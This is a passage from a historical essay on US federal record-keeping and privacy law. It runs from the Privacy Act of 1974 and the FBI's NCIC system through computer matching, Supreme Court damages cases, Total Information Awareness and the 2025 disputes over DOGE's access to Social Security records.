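The Army could have kept a dossier on a peaceful protester and still satisfied four of the five principles, provided it announced that the file existed, let the protester read and correct it, and kept it accurate and secure. Only the third principle limits what an organization may do with records it already has, and it comes closest to Alan Westin's definition of privacy as control over what others learn. Much of the later dispute over the Privacy Act concerned how far this principle would bind federal agencies.

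### Watergate and FEDNET

The Watergate scandal, which began with a break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters in June 1972, showed that a president's staff would use government records against particular enemies. Investigators uncovered lists of the White House's opponents, attempts to misuse tax returns, and a burglary at the office of the psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Ervin also chaired the Senate's Watergate committee.

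A less famous case from the same period more closely resembled the data center. In January 1973 Nixon signed an order that let the Agriculture Department inspect about three million farmers' tax returns to compile mailing lists for statistical surveys. No one planned to harm any farmer, but the farmers had given the information to the tax service and had never agreed to its use elsewhere. The House Government Operations Committee unanimously condemned the order, and the administration withdrew it in the spring of 1974.

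By then Nixon had taken up privacy. He discussed it in his State of the Union message in January 1974, and the next month he set up a cabinet-level committee on privacy under Gerald Ford, his vice president. Ford soon opposed a project of his own administration. The General Services Administration, which buys equipment for federal agencies, had invited bids for a network of computer centers called FEDNET. Ford warned in a speech that the network could give the agency personal information from the files of many departments. He compared the network to a nuclear reactor, whose safeguards engineers design before construction, and asked for a "privacy impact statement" first. The agency halted the network that year.

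The FEDNET plan ended more quickly than the National Data Center plan, although both would have made it easier to combine agencies' records for purposes their sponsors considered routine. Budget Bureau officials defended the data center to members of Congress from 1966 to 1968. In 1974 congressional committees objected to FEDNET, and the vice president joined them. FEDNET also had no outside scholars asking for it, whereas economists had asked for the data center.

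### What Congress took out of the Senate bill

Ervin and three other senators introduced the main privacy bill, S. 3418, in the spring of 1974. It was much stronger than the law that followed. *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (Senate Committee on Government Operations, 1974) describes how the committee had already weakened the bill by September.

| | Bill as introduced | Senate committee's version | Privacy Act |
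|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A Federal Privacy Board that could order violators to stop | A Privacy Protection Commission that could investigate and report | A temporary study commission, with guidelines from the president's budget office |
| Coverage | Federal, state, local and private files | Federal files and some systems built with federal money or contracts | Federal files and contractors who run them for an agency |
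| Social Security numbers | No one may demand a number unless federal law requires it | Dropped, and left for the commission to study | Governments may not penalize people for withholding a number, with large exceptions |

The committee said that it lacked the evidence to justify giving a privacy board broad regulatory powers. It thought that individuals could enforce their rights through the agencies and then the courts, and that an adversarial commission would get less cooperation. The administration opposed even a commission without enforcement powers, and the House bill did not create any commission. In the final compromise, Congress created a seven-member Privacy Protection Study Commission for two years and asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the successor to the Budget Bureau, to write guidelines for the agencies.

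The committee's trust in the agencies is hard to reconcile with its own report, in which it complained that earlier inquiries had run into delays, withheld data and the "camouflage of governmental activities". Its members knew that the Army had misled Congress for a year. They were relying on voluntary reform and on the threat that Congress might give the commission more power later. That threat became much weaker once Congress made the commission temporary.

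Banks, businesses and trade associations opposed the bill's original coverage of private firms. They said that compliance would cost too much, that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already applied to some of them, and that Congress had not held enough hearings on the others. The ACLU argued that private files could do as much damage as government files, and cited five credit companies with files on 54 million people.

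Industry had some influential allies on this point. Westin warned that registering tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind would be impractical and dangerous, and preferred a commission that would push companies toward voluntary codes. Richardson wanted hearings on each industry before Congress regulated it. According to History News Network's *America's Privacy Policy*, some senators thought a government commission investigating companies' files would be as bad as the Army's program. The committee said it had neither the time nor the staff to draft rules for the private sector. Computer companies were generally friendly to a law on government files. That July, IBM had bought a full page in Newsweek to endorse four privacy principles much like Richardson's five.

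The Senate bill listed the purposes for which an agency could disclose records outside the agency, and required consent for any others. The House bill added an exception for "routine" transfers. An agency could describe a use in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, and then disclose records for that use without asking for consent. The House committee said it did not want to impede "the orderly conduct of government", and many transfers were certainly harmless, such as one office sending another the details it needed to mail a pension check.

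The House committee's report does not name who proposed the exception, but it explains that staff members worked out much of the technical detail in informal meetings with officials from OMB and Ford's privacy committee. OMB later called the bill "generally consistent" with its views, and had circulated a draft executive order modeled on it. The main push for the exception probably came from the executive branch, which would otherwise have had to collect all those consents. The committee saw the risk that agencies would hide unusual transfers in the routine category and promised to watch for it, but it left the term undefined. The final text defines a routine use as one "compatible with the purpose" for which the agency collected the record, and lets the agency make the first judgment of what is compatible.

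The House committee had barred agencies from keeping records on anyone's political or religious beliefs or activities, unless a statute or the person concerned allowed it. Richard Ichord of Missouri, who chaired the House Internal Security Committee, won a further exception for authorized law enforcement. The Civil Service Commission got most of the protection it sought for its hiring tests and for witnesses who spoke in confidence about job applicants.

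The Senate passed its bill on November 21 and the House passed its own on December 11, which left only days before the Congress ended. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen, 1975), a manual for agencies that had to comply, explains that there was no time for the usual conference committee, so a few members settled the differences informally. Their staffs wrote an explanation, and Ervin and William Moorhead, the House sponsor, each put a copy into the Congressional Record. The two copies differed in several places, so anyone who wanted to know what Congress meant had to read both. Ford, by then president, signed the bill on December 31, 1974. Most of it took effect the following September.

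### What the Act requires

The Privacy Act covers federal records that an agency looks up by a person's name or identifying number. It protects citizens and permanent residents, and it applies to both paper and computer records. If an agency has information about someone but files it only by date or county, most of the Act does not apply.

Under the Privacy Act, when a farmer applied for a loan from the Agriculture Department in 1976, the department had to explain on the form which law allowed it to ask its questions, what it would do with the answers, and what would happen if the farmer left some blank. It could keep only information that was relevant and necessary to a purpose the law gave it, which included the farmer's income and debts but not the farmer's opinion of the president.

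The department must also have published a notice in the Federal Register. It would state roughly that the county offices keep a system called Farm Loan Applicants, which covers everyone who has applied for a loan and contains their financial statements and repayment histories. It would add that the department sends payment details to the Treasury, which issues the checks, and that applicants may write to a named official to see their files. Miller has probably never read the Federal Register. The notice is more useful to reporters, congressional staff and lawyers, who can learn from it that the system exists.

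When the department approves the loan, it sends the Treasury Miller's name, address and loan amount. The law permits this disclosure because the notice lists it as a routine use and paying the loan is compatible with the reason she gave the information. The department must record the date, purpose and recipient, and keep the record for at least five years. It may not sell a tractor dealer a list of new borrowers. A prosecutor can get Miller's file without her consent by sending a written request that specifies the records and the investigation.

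If Miller asks to see her file and finds a debt she has already paid, she can ask for a correction. If the department refuses, she can appeal, add a statement of disagreement that goes out with the disputed entry, and sue. To win damages, she must show that the department acted intentionally or willfully and caused her an actual loss.

Suppose the department wants to send every borrower's file to the welfare agencies, which would look for people who had hidden their income. The third of the 1973 principles would require the borrowers' consent, but the Act would let the department publish a new routine use, wait thirty days for comments, and argue that catching fraud is compatible with running a loan program. Miller would have to persuade a judge that the two were incompatible. The Act also lets the CIA and criminal law enforcement agencies exempt their systems from most of its requirements,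 though they must still publish notices that the systems exist.

### What did most to produce the law

The sponsors of the Privacy Act seem to have been reacting to more than Watergate, although reporters often call the Act a response to that scandal. According to History News Network, the sponsors also had in mind the loyalty investigations of the 1950s, the Army's files and arrests based on wrong computer records, and they wanted to act before computers spread further. Much of the evidence supports this view. Richardson's committee had finished its work before the Watergate hearings ended. *The Privacy Act of 1974* (Zang, 2024), a law review history, dates the consensus behind the Act to about 1971, the year of Ervin's hearings on the Army.

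That consensus took three years to produce a law. The first House bill to let people see their federal records got a hearing in June 1972 and went no further. By 1974, both parties needed to show that they would restrain the government. Almost every witness on S. 3418 cited Watergate, and the ACLU's witness called it "the symbolic catalyst" of the interest in privacy. Three days after he replaced Nixon, Ford promised Congress tough laws against invasions of privacy. Ervin was also about to retire, and without that pressure his bill might well have died, as his ban on military surveillance did.

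Watergate was therefore the main reason a law passed in 1974, but the Army's files had more influence on its contents. The restriction on political records was a direct response to the Army's program, and the ban on secret systems would have exposed that program. The inquiry also gave Ervin four years of evidence and a staff who knew how agencies avoided questions.

The data center dispute played a smaller and earlier part in bringing about the Privacy Act. Kraus describes the Act as the culmination of fears about the center, and the Senate committee said it wanted to prevent even an unofficial national data bank from forming. By 1970, however, the dispute had produced a postponement and a circle of experts but no law on federal files.

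The evidence also helps explain the Act's narrow reach. Both scandals that persuaded Congress were abuses by the government. The Senate committee had years of testimony about soldiers and White House aides but comparatively little about banks, insurers and employers, and it gave that lack of a hearing record as a reason to leave private companies out.

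## Systems that survived opposition: FBI records and private files

In the winter of 1965–66, while Budget Bureau officials were considering Dunn's report on the data center, the Justice Department approved a computer system that police would use to look up named people. Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach authorized it on January 20, 1966, in a memorandum to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. According to *Evolution to Computerized Criminal History Records*, a chapter in a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, Katzenbach thought the FBI needed no new law because it already collected criminal records and exchanged them with local police. The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) opened on January 27, 1967, when the data center was still only a proposal.

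### A system that police used every day

The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) began with lists of wanted people and stolen property. A police force looking for a stolen car sent its plate number through the state's computer center to the FBI's computer in Washington. Any officer in the network could then check a plate by radioing a colleague at a terminal. In May 1967 a New York City patrolman asked about a suspicious parked car and learned within 90 seconds that it had been stolen in Boston a month earlier. Government Technology's *Crime Networks* gives this as the system's first recorded identification. Officers had to confirm a match with the force that had entered the record, because that force might have recovered the car since.

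The National Crime Information Center began with fourteen police forces and one FBI field office. The Office of Technology Assessment reports about 23,000 records at launch and more than 260,000 by September 1967. The FBI's *National Crime Information Center (NCIC)* page gives 356,784 at launch, which probably comes from a later count because it exceeds the September figure. Daily traffic rose from about 10,000 entries and inquiries in September 1967 to more than 250,000 by 1978, when over 6,000 terminals were connected.

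Federal money helped the network spread. The FBI paid for the central computers and the lines to each state, and local forces paid for their own terminals. In Massachusetts a terminal cost a town about $2,000 a year, and at first a federal subsidy covered 40 percent of that. The telephone company, which leased out the equipment, sent its sales staff to 117 towns. These details come from *Fighting the Police Computer System* (Robinson, 1971), an account by an activist who opposed the system.

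Wayland, a Boston suburb of 3,500 families, debated its NCIC terminal at two town meetings. In 1970, opponents moved to cut NCIC from the police budget and lost by 3 to 1. They tried again in 1971 with a leaflet and lost by about 2 to 1. The police chief told the 1971 meeting that NCIC had directly led to the return of four of the previous year's six runaways, while the opponents could only warn about future abuses. They did win a vote requiring the police to report each year how often they used the system and what came of it, but Robinson doubted that anyone could enforce the requirement.

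The FBI left criminal histories out of the first version of NCIC so that it could get the simpler files working. With federal grants, several states then developed a way to exchange the histories and showed that it worked by linking six states to a computer at the Michigan State Police headquarters. In December 1970 the attorney general gave the national system to the FBI rather than leaving it to a group of states. The criminal-history file opened as part of NCIC in November 1971.

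### Critics in both parties

The criminal-history file caused far more controversy than the lists of stolen cars. An arrest record can follow someone who did nothing wrong, and many records did not show what happened after the arrest. In 1966 Hoover had promised that nobody could use NCIC to embarrass a citizen with an old traffic violation or gossip. *A More Perfect Privacy* (Citron, 2024) shows that such promises did little to reassure Congress. Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican, complained that the FBI had received money for the system before anyone had worked out a philosophy for using it. Senator Barry Goldwater said that "total control requires total information." Don Edwards, a California Democrat and former FBI agent, warned that an arrest could make someone seem "a job risk, credit risk, tenant risk or student risk".

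Some police forces were already using records this way. According to Robinson, police in Lenexa, Kansas, checked the records of prospective tenants for apartment owners, and a police spokesman defended the service by saying it had kept several undesirables out of town. The danger was greatest for Black Americans, because police disproportionately arrested them without good grounds.

Francis Sargent, the Republican governor of Massachusetts, refused to connect the state's criminal records to NCIC, the FBI's file. Massachusetts law allowed its system to hold only records related to convictions and to share them only with law enforcement, but NCIC had no such limits. Sargent told Congress about a man who had served a sentence, received a pardon, moved to another state and enrolled in college. The college expelled him when it received a record of the conviction, and would not take him back even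 after the governor's office explained the pardon.

The federal government put heavy pressure on Massachusetts. In June 1973 the Justice Department sued for access to the state's files. The Small Business Administration threatened to withhold $30 million in disaster aid and loans, and the Defense Department froze 2,400 jobs in the state. Elliot Richardson, who had commissioned the 1973 report on fair information practices and was now attorney general, dropped the suit that September.

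Sargent's refusal covered only the criminal-history file. Boston's police had been among the first members of NCIC, and more than 160 Massachusetts towns had joined by 1971. Cost also kept states out of the file. New York and Pennsylvania withdrew in 1974 because they could not justify paying to update duplicate records, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *A Preliminary Assessment of the National Crime Information Center* (1978). Only 12 states were contributing records by then.

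### Menard v. Mitchell

The FBI also had a much older collection of fingerprint cards, with arrest records on about 19 million people. Local governments could send in a job or license applicant's fingerprints and receive any arrest record. Gesell (1971) gave examples in *Menard v. Mitchell*. Denver fingerprinted everyone who applied for a driver's license; Manalapan, Florida, fingerprinted gardeners and domestic servants; and Provincetown, Massachusetts, fingerprinted any nonresident looking for work.

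Dale Menard was a 19-year-old student when Los Angeles police found him on a park bench early one morning in August 1965. Someone had reported a prowler nearby, and a wallet that was not Menard's lay on the ground. The police held him for two days and released him after finding nothing to connect him with a crime. They had already sent the FBI his fingerprints and a record of a burglary arrest. His mother wrote letters for more than a year, but the FBI, the Los Angeles police and the state's justice department each replied that it had no power to remove the record. Menard sued in 1968.

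Judge Gerhard Gesell ruled on June 15, 1971, that the FBI could not give arrest records to anyone outside the federal government for decisions on jobs or licenses. He reasoned that sending unproven accusations across the country invaded people's privacy, and that only Congress could decide whether the public needed this. The 1930 law under which the FBI kept the records did not mention employment, and neither did the debates on it, so Gesell read it as a law to help police, courts and prisons work together. The FBI also could not control what local agencies did with the records, and applicants might never learn that an old arrest was the reason they were turned down.

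The Justice Department relied on the same 1930 law as its authority for NCIC. But Gesell did not object to police sharing records for police work, so his ruling did not affect the core of the new system. He called on Congress to write a national policy with penalties and safeguards.

Congress instead restored the old practice. In September 1971 Senator Alan Bible of Nevada proposed a rider, a provision attached to a spending bill, that let the FBI send out records as it had before the case, and it became law by the end of the year. Riders are hard to defeat because a legislator who objects may have to vote against the whole bill. The FBI still bases its checks for state and local employers and licensing offices on a similar provision passed in 1972, Public Law 92-544. A state must first pass a law authorizing the checks, and the U.S. attorney general must approve that law.

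In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the FBI to remove Menard's record from its criminal files, since the FBI knew that nobody had linked him to a crime. Leventhal (1974), in *Menard v. Saxbe*, rejected the FBI's claim to be a passive recipient of other agencies' records and compared the FBI to "a step-up transformer". Clearing his name took Menard nearly nine years, but the court told others in his position to sue their local police in most cases.

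### The bills of 1974 and their substitutes

In February 1974 Congress was considering two bills on criminal-record systems. Sam Ervin's would have set up a federal commission to regulate the systems. Roman Hruska of Nebraska introduced the other, written by the Justice Department, in the Senate. Edwards's earlier bill would have made agencies destroy arrest records after two years and conviction records after ten. Agencies that broke its rules could have been barred for two years from collecting such data.

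None of these bills passed, and neither did a new version in 1975. Citron mainly blames the opposition of law enforcement agencies, which then included the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission as well as the Justice Department. Deputy Attorney General Harold Tyler argued in 1975 that a detail as innocent as someone entering a telephone booth could turn out to be the most important clue. Newspaper publishers also objected, because sealed records would make it harder to report on the police and courts.

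The Office of Technology Assessment gives another reason, which is that the Justice Department had begun drafting its own regulations, making the matter somewhat less urgent. Congress had ordered such regulations in 1973 through an amendment by Edward Kennedy, meant as a stopgap until a fuller law passed. The final regulations, issued in 1976, let each state decide who could see its records. They had some effect, as the number of states that let people inspect their own criminal records rose from 12 in 1974 to 43 in 1981, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *An Assessment of Alternatives for a National Computerized Criminal History System* (1982). The records themselves improved less, with states learning the outcome of 52 percent of arrests on average in 1970 and 66 percent in 1982.

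The failure of these bills also left a gap in the Privacy Act's protections. Congress had allowed the Act's exemptions for law enforcement partly because it expected a separate law on criminal records. In 2003 the FBI used these exemptions to free NCIC from the Act's requirement that records be accurate. By 2015 the system was handling 12.6 million transactions a day.

### Where Congress could still say no

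Ervin's 1974 warning that with complex new systems, "once they go into operation, it is too late to correct our mistakes" was too pessimistic about one part of NCIC. In 1973 the FBI had asked to add message switching, which would let its computer relay messages between police in different states. Critics feared that the FBI could then monitor police communications throughout the country. Successive attorneys general hesitated, and under pressure from Edwards the Justice Department withdrew one approval less than two months after granting it.

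In 1979 NCIC was still running on IBM System/360 computers of a model first sold in 1965, and they kept breaking down. The FBI needed Congress's consent to upgrade them. Congress agreed on the condition that the FBI would not use the new machines for message switching and would let government auditors check that it complied.

The central file of criminal histories also shrank. In 1976 the FBI asked to give it up, complaining that everyone had "grossly underestimated" its cost. Federal and state officials eventually settled on the Interstate Identification Index, which holds names and identifying details and shows which states have a record on someone. The states keep their own full records. By December 2005, 48 states belonged to the index, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics.

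The index gave states more control over their records, as Sargent had wanted, and left fewer full dossiers in Washington. Opponents had reshaped the system, but it still let police obtain a person's record from another state.

### Did stopping the data center help private companies?

Private files on individuals also kept growing, and several writers connect this growth to the defeat of the National Data Center. Acker argues that the government's failure to build the center gave companies room to combine data for their own profit. Bassney and Clemens say that private organizations filled the gap by expanding what they already did, and that the government has depended on privately managed data ever since. The historian Jill Lepore, in a podcast episode described by The Living Library, treats the center as a missed chance to make rules about data before the internet spread and companies made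 the rules themselves.

The weakest of these ideas is that the center's failure opened a market. Credit Data Corporation started its computerized bureau in 1965, before Dunn had finished his report. According to Robinson, the Retail Credit Company, which investigated people for insurers, had 45 million dossiers by 1971. It could hardly have built them all in the three years after the Budget Bureau postponed the center. Acker notes that insurers, credit bureaus, polling firms and advertising agencies were already collecting data on a large scale in 1966.

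The center would also have been a poor substitute for these companies. A lender such as a department store wants to know whether a particular applicant pays bills on time, which the anonymous statistics Kaysen proposed could not have shown. Lenders had a strong reason to buy credit reports, since each bad loan cost them money, and falling computer prices made the files cheaper to keep.

Lepore's point about rules is harder to dismiss, because a debate over how to run a center might have led to a wider debate about data. But Kaysen's plan did not cover company files, and Congress could regulate companies without creating a center, as it did with credit bureaus in 1970.

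Bassney and Clemens's claim that the government depends on private data is better supported. Citron describes police and intelligence agencies buying access to data brokers' files, including the locations of cellphone users. Federal rules may not apply if an agency consults a company's system without copying the data into its own. Robinson reports that information was also sold in the other direction, from New York State's criminal-record system to Retail Credit, detective agencies and American Airlines.

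The data center would probably not have prevented this trade. The budget office had promised to keep investigators' files out of it, so neither detectives nor lenders would have had much use for it. The campaign against the center may have encouraged people to see privacy mainly as protection from the government, but Gallagher's subcommittee had moved on to credit bureaus by March 1968. Companies would probably have built most of their files whether or not the center existed.

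### Lotus MarketPlace

In 1990 and 1991, opponents stopped a private data product. Lotus Development, a software company best known for its 1-2-3 spreadsheet, announced MarketPlace: Households in April 1990. Its partner was Equifax, the former Retail Credit Company. The product's compact discs would have held the names and addresses of about 120 million Americans, with estimates of their income and buying habits. A small business would have paid $695 for the software and its first 5,000 names. A pizza shop could have used it to print mailing labels for nearby families in a certain income range.

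Large marketers had long bought similar lists, but MarketPlace would have put them on an ordinary office computer. Lotus left out telephone numbers and did not let users search for a person by name. Critics replied that people had never agreed to be on the discs, and that anyone who asked to be removed would remain on every copy already sold, a problem that had also arisen with the Army's files.

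The protest spread by email and through online discussion groups, where people passed around the email address of Lotus's chief executive, Jim Manzi. About 30,000 people asked the company to remove their names. Lotus and Equifax canceled the product on January 23, 1991, before it went on sale, although no law required them to.

Lotus had far more to lose than Equifax. Its main customers were the computer users who were complaining, and it could drop MarketPlace and go on selling spreadsheets. Equifax kept its credit files, though that August it announced it would stop selling marketing lists drawn from them. The protest did not stop a rival, Trans Union, which went on selling such lists until 2001, when a federal appeals court upheld an order against it based on the Fair Credit Reporting Act's limits on the use of credit reports.

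Other companies compiled marketing lists from sources that the Act did not cover, such as public records, warranty cards and magazine subscriptions. Online data brokers later took over much of this business. According to Citron, their dossiers can hold thousands of details about one person. The protest had stopped a cheap product for small businesses, but the larger trade in the same kind of information continued.

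### What the survivors had

| System | Running before the main opposition? | Who wanted it | Needed new approval? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Data Center | No | Economists and a few budget officials | In practice, yes | Stopped |
| NCIC's lists of stolen property and wanted people | Yes | The FBI and local police | No | Survived |
| NCIC message switching | No | The FBI | Yes | Blocked |
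| Credit bureaus | Yes | Lenders and insurers | No | Regulated |
| Lotus MarketPlace | No | Lotus and Equifax | Not from the government | Withdrawn |

These cases are few, and their advantages tended to come together, so it is hard to say how much each advantage mattered. Message switching is the best test. It had the same sponsor and public-safety purpose as the rest of NCIC, but the FBI had to ask permission for it. Opponents could block it by withholding consent, but to limit the files already in use, they had to pass a law over the objections of police, prosecutors and several federal agencies.

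A system already in use also had people who would notice if it disappeared. Police in Wayland could name runaways who had come home. Lenders used credit reports every day, and Congress regulated the bureaus without seriously considering closing them. The data center's sponsors could offer only a forecast of better statistics, and most of those who would have benefited had never heard of it.

NCIC's public-safety purpose made its critics look as if they were protecting criminals, and it brought thousands of local police forces to the FBI's side. The data center, by contrast, had little support from the Census Bureau. But the credit bureaus survived without a public-safety purpose. The FBI's political strength also had limits, since it won the Bible rider but could not get message switching.

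Lotus didn't need permission from Congress to sell MarketPlace, but it needed its customers' goodwill, which they could withdraw faster than Congress could hold hearings. Equifax's credit files were less vulnerable to opposition because lenders paid for them and the people described in them had no practical way to take their business elsewhere.

NCIC was probably easiest to stop in 1966, after Katzenbach's memorandum and before the system opened the following January, while it still had no records or users. For most of that time, the members of Congress who worried about computer files were arguing about the data center.

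## How well the Privacy Act has held

The Privacy Act banned agencies from disclosing records without consent, but its exception for routine uses weakened the ban because each agency judged for itself which uses were compatible with the purpose for which the records were collected. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had published the five fair information practices, but in 1977, two years after the Act took effect, it relied on the exception to search the records of millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything.

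### Computer matching

A computer match compares two whole sets of records to find the people who appear in both. Joseph Califano, the department's secretary, announced Project Match in November 1977. It compared the rolls of Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash welfare program, with the federal civilian payroll. The aim was to find government employees who were collecting welfare they had no right to. A match of this kind ran as follows:

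1. Operators ran the two tapes side by side, and the computer listed a "hit" whenever the same Social Security number appeared on both.
2. Staff checked the hits against names, dates and wages. A clerk might have mistyped a number, a mother might have left welfare before she started her job, or her pay might have been so low that she still qualified.
3. Caseworkers questioned the people who were left. They could then cut off benefits, demand repayment or send a case to a prosecutor.

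The first run produced about 33,000 hits. Checking cut the list to roughly 7,000, and prosecutors eventually charged a few dozen people. The welfare department wanted the names, whereas the National Data Center's staff would have ignored them.

Ordinary fraud investigators request records about someone they already suspect, but a computer match searches everyone's records to find suspects. The Civil Service Commission, which held payroll data, already listed a routine use that let it share records indicating a possible violation of law. Its general counsel at first objected that nothing at the matching stage indicated that any particular employee had broken the law, but the commission eventually agreed.

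The department had a reasonable case. Asking for consent would have been useless, since anyone cheating would refuse, and a person on a full federal salary who also draws welfare is taking money meant for the poor. Officials could also argue that a payroll exists to pay people what the government owes them, and that stopping improper payments is compatible with that purpose. But every agency has an interest in preventing fraud, so the same reasoning would make nearly any comparison of government files a routine use.

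Matching spread quickly. OMB, the president's budget office, issued guidelines for it in 1979 and loosened them in 1982. In 1984 Congress required states to check welfare applicants' incomes against other records. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported in 1986 that the number of federal matches had nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984. It warned that matching and networks were rapidly creating a de facto national database on most Americans. Edgar Dunn had foreseen in 1965 that agencies could link their files without a central building.

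### What Congress added in 1988

Congress amended the Privacy Act in 1988 with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act. An agency that wants to match records with another agency or a state must now sign a written agreement that states the purpose, the records and the expected savings. Each agency's data integrity board must approve the agreement, which lapses after 18 months unless the board renews it. The agency that receives the records may not copy them or pass them on unless a law or the match itself requires it.

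The Act's most useful part protects people after a computer match flags them. If a match suggests that a woman on welfare has an unreported job, the agency must check the fact independently, tell her what it found and normally give her 30 days to answer before it cuts her benefits. These rules would have spared many people in Project Match an unfounded accusation.

The 1988 Act regulates how agencies match records but leaves them largely free to decide whether to match them. An agency's data integrity board is made up of its own officials, who seldom have a reason to refuse their colleagues. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that the law had done little to improve agencies' decisions about matches. The Act also applies mainly to matches involving federal benefits, debts owed to the government and federal payrolls, and exempts several kinds of tax and law enforcement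 matching.

Congress added a clause to the 1988 Act that recalls the fight of 1966. It provides that nothing in the Act authorizes "a national data bank that combines, merges, or links information" from other agencies' files, or the direct linking of their computer systems. Sparkle Sooknanan, a federal judge in Washington, cited the clause in a June 2026 opinion, which the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) reprints. The clause only prevents agencies from using the Act as their authority, so an agency that finds permission in another law can still link its files, although opponents of data sharing often treat the clause as a ban.

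### Suing under the Privacy Act

No independent body enforces the Privacy Act. The study commission that Congress created in place of a permanent board finished its work in 1977, and OMB, which writes guidelines for the agencies, answers to the president. According to Sooknanan's opinion, the commission found in 1976 that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had been giving out taxpayers' names, addresses and Social Security numbers, mainly to find people who had not filed returns. The IRS had continued to do so after the Privacy Act passed, although the Act appeared to restrict such disclosures. The commission recommended a law to permit them, and Congress passed one.

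The word "compatible" also remained loosely defined. OMB advised in 1987 that a routine use could be any use the executive branch considered necessary and proper. Two years later a federal appeals court in Philadelphia set a stricter test, requiring "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the reason for collecting a record and the reason for disclosing it. In 1993, however, two appeals judges in Washington wrote that a disclosure is compatible as long as it does not conflict with the original purpose. Almost any disclosure would pass that test, since sending a copy of a record elsewhere rarely stops the first agency from using it.

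That leaves lawsuits by the people in the files, and the Supreme Court has made these hard to win. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Labor Department had used coal miners' Social Security numbers to identify their claims for black lung benefits, and had printed the numbers on hearing notices that it sent to other miners, employers and lawyers. One miner, Buck Doe, testified that he was "torn" by worry about the disclosure. The Act promises at least $1,000 to a person entitled to recover, but the Court ruled 6 to 3 that this minimum goes only to someone who first proves actual damages. Because Doe had proved none, he received nothing.

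*FAA v. Cooper* (2012) arose from a computer match. The Transportation Department gave the Social Security Administration a list of about 45,000 licensed pilots in northern California, and Social Security checked it against its disability rolls. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot with HIV, had hidden the diagnosis from the Federal Aviation Administration but disclosed it to Social Security to get benefits. Cooper pleaded guilty to making a false statement, then sued over the exchange of records. The trial judge found that the agencies had broken the Privacy Act. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 that Cooper could recover nothing for humiliation and distress, because the Act's "actual damages" cover only proven financial loss.

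The majority based this narrow reading on the rule that courts usually interpret a law in the government's favor when it is unclear whether Congress has agreed to let people sue for money. But the usual harm from a disclosed record is shame or fear, and under the ruling people get no compensation for it. Zang argues that federal courts weakened the Act by relying on older privacy tort law, which compensates people for particular injuries, when Congress had meant to give people control over their data.

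The Act lets a judge order an agency to show people their files or correct them, but it does not provide for orders to stop unlawful disclosures. Challengers therefore use the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets courts set aside agency actions that break other laws. The Court mentioned this option in footnotes in both damages cases. The Justice Department now argues that challengers cannot use the 1946 law this way, because Congress chose damages as the remedy and allowed only individuals, not organizations, to sue. If the department is right, an agency could break the disclosure rule on a large scale and no private plaintiff could use the Privacy Act to make it stop. Sooknanan rejected the argument, partly because an appeals court had allowed a similar suit in 1988.

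### Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, which had paid for ILLIAC IV and the Cambridge Project, began a program called Total Information Awareness. John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, ran it. He reasoned that terrorists preparing an attack leave traces when they rent apartments, buy chemicals and book flights, and that software might recognize the combination if it could search enough government and commercial records.

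A search for patterns needs records on everyone, because the searchers do not yet know whom they are looking for. It also produces many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 300 million are plotting attacks, and that the software catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 990 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so only about one in 300 of the people flagged would be a plotter.

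The Privacy Act had little to do with the fate of the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness program. The program was still research, and the Act did not cover the commercial records it might have searched. Newspapers drew attention to the program in November 2002, and in early 2003 Congress restricted its use on Americans. The Pentagon renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness that May, but Congress cut off its funding in September.

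Congress stopped the public program, but a classified part of the spending law let some of its tools continue for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the main components had moved, under the new code names Basketball and Topsail, to a research office at the National Security Agency, which was much harder to monitor.

### "Information silos" and the Department of Government Efficiency

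On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on eliminating "information silos", the barriers that keep agencies from seeing one another's records. It directed agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records, and to remove guidance that prevented sharing between agencies. It also called for federal access to data from state programs that receive federal money. Dunn and Kaysen had wanted to overcome the same separation between agencies, but to produce statistics. The order's stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse, which requires identifying individuals.

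The government's case for combining files is stronger than it was in 1977. Federal agencies estimated that they made $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 fiscal year, and an agency that cannot see another's records may go on paying someone who has died or no longer qualifies. But many improper payments result from mistakes or missing paperwork, and combining files will not fix all of those. The order also told agencies to act within the law, so it could not suspend the Privacy Act. Challengers have mostly sued over what particular agencies did with their records.

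The best-known suit concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team Trump set up in January 2025 to cut spending. Two unions and a retirees' group sued to keep it out of Social Security's files. The Act lets an agency's own employees see records they need for their work. The government said DOGE staff at Social Security were employees who needed the files to detect fraud and modernize the systems. The challengers said a general hope of finding fraud did not justify seeing the records of nearly everyone in the country.

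In the spring of 2025, Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland found that the challengers were likely to win under the Privacy Act and said the project was "essentially engaged in a fishing expedition", according to *DOGE Wins at Supreme Court; Conservative Majority Ends Limits on Data Access*. She let the team use anonymized records, and identifiable ones if it explained in writing why it needed them. An appeals court voted 9 to 6 to leave those limits in place.

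In June 2025 the Supreme Court lifted the limits on DOGE's access while the case continued. The Court's three Democratic appointees objected (Lambert, *Supreme Court Sides With Trump in Two DOGE Suits*). The short order did not decide whether the access broke the Act, and the Court still had not done so by December 2026. Social Security whistleblowers have since warned that changes to the agency's technology exposed the personal data of millions of people, according to History News Network.

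### Checking voters with SAVE

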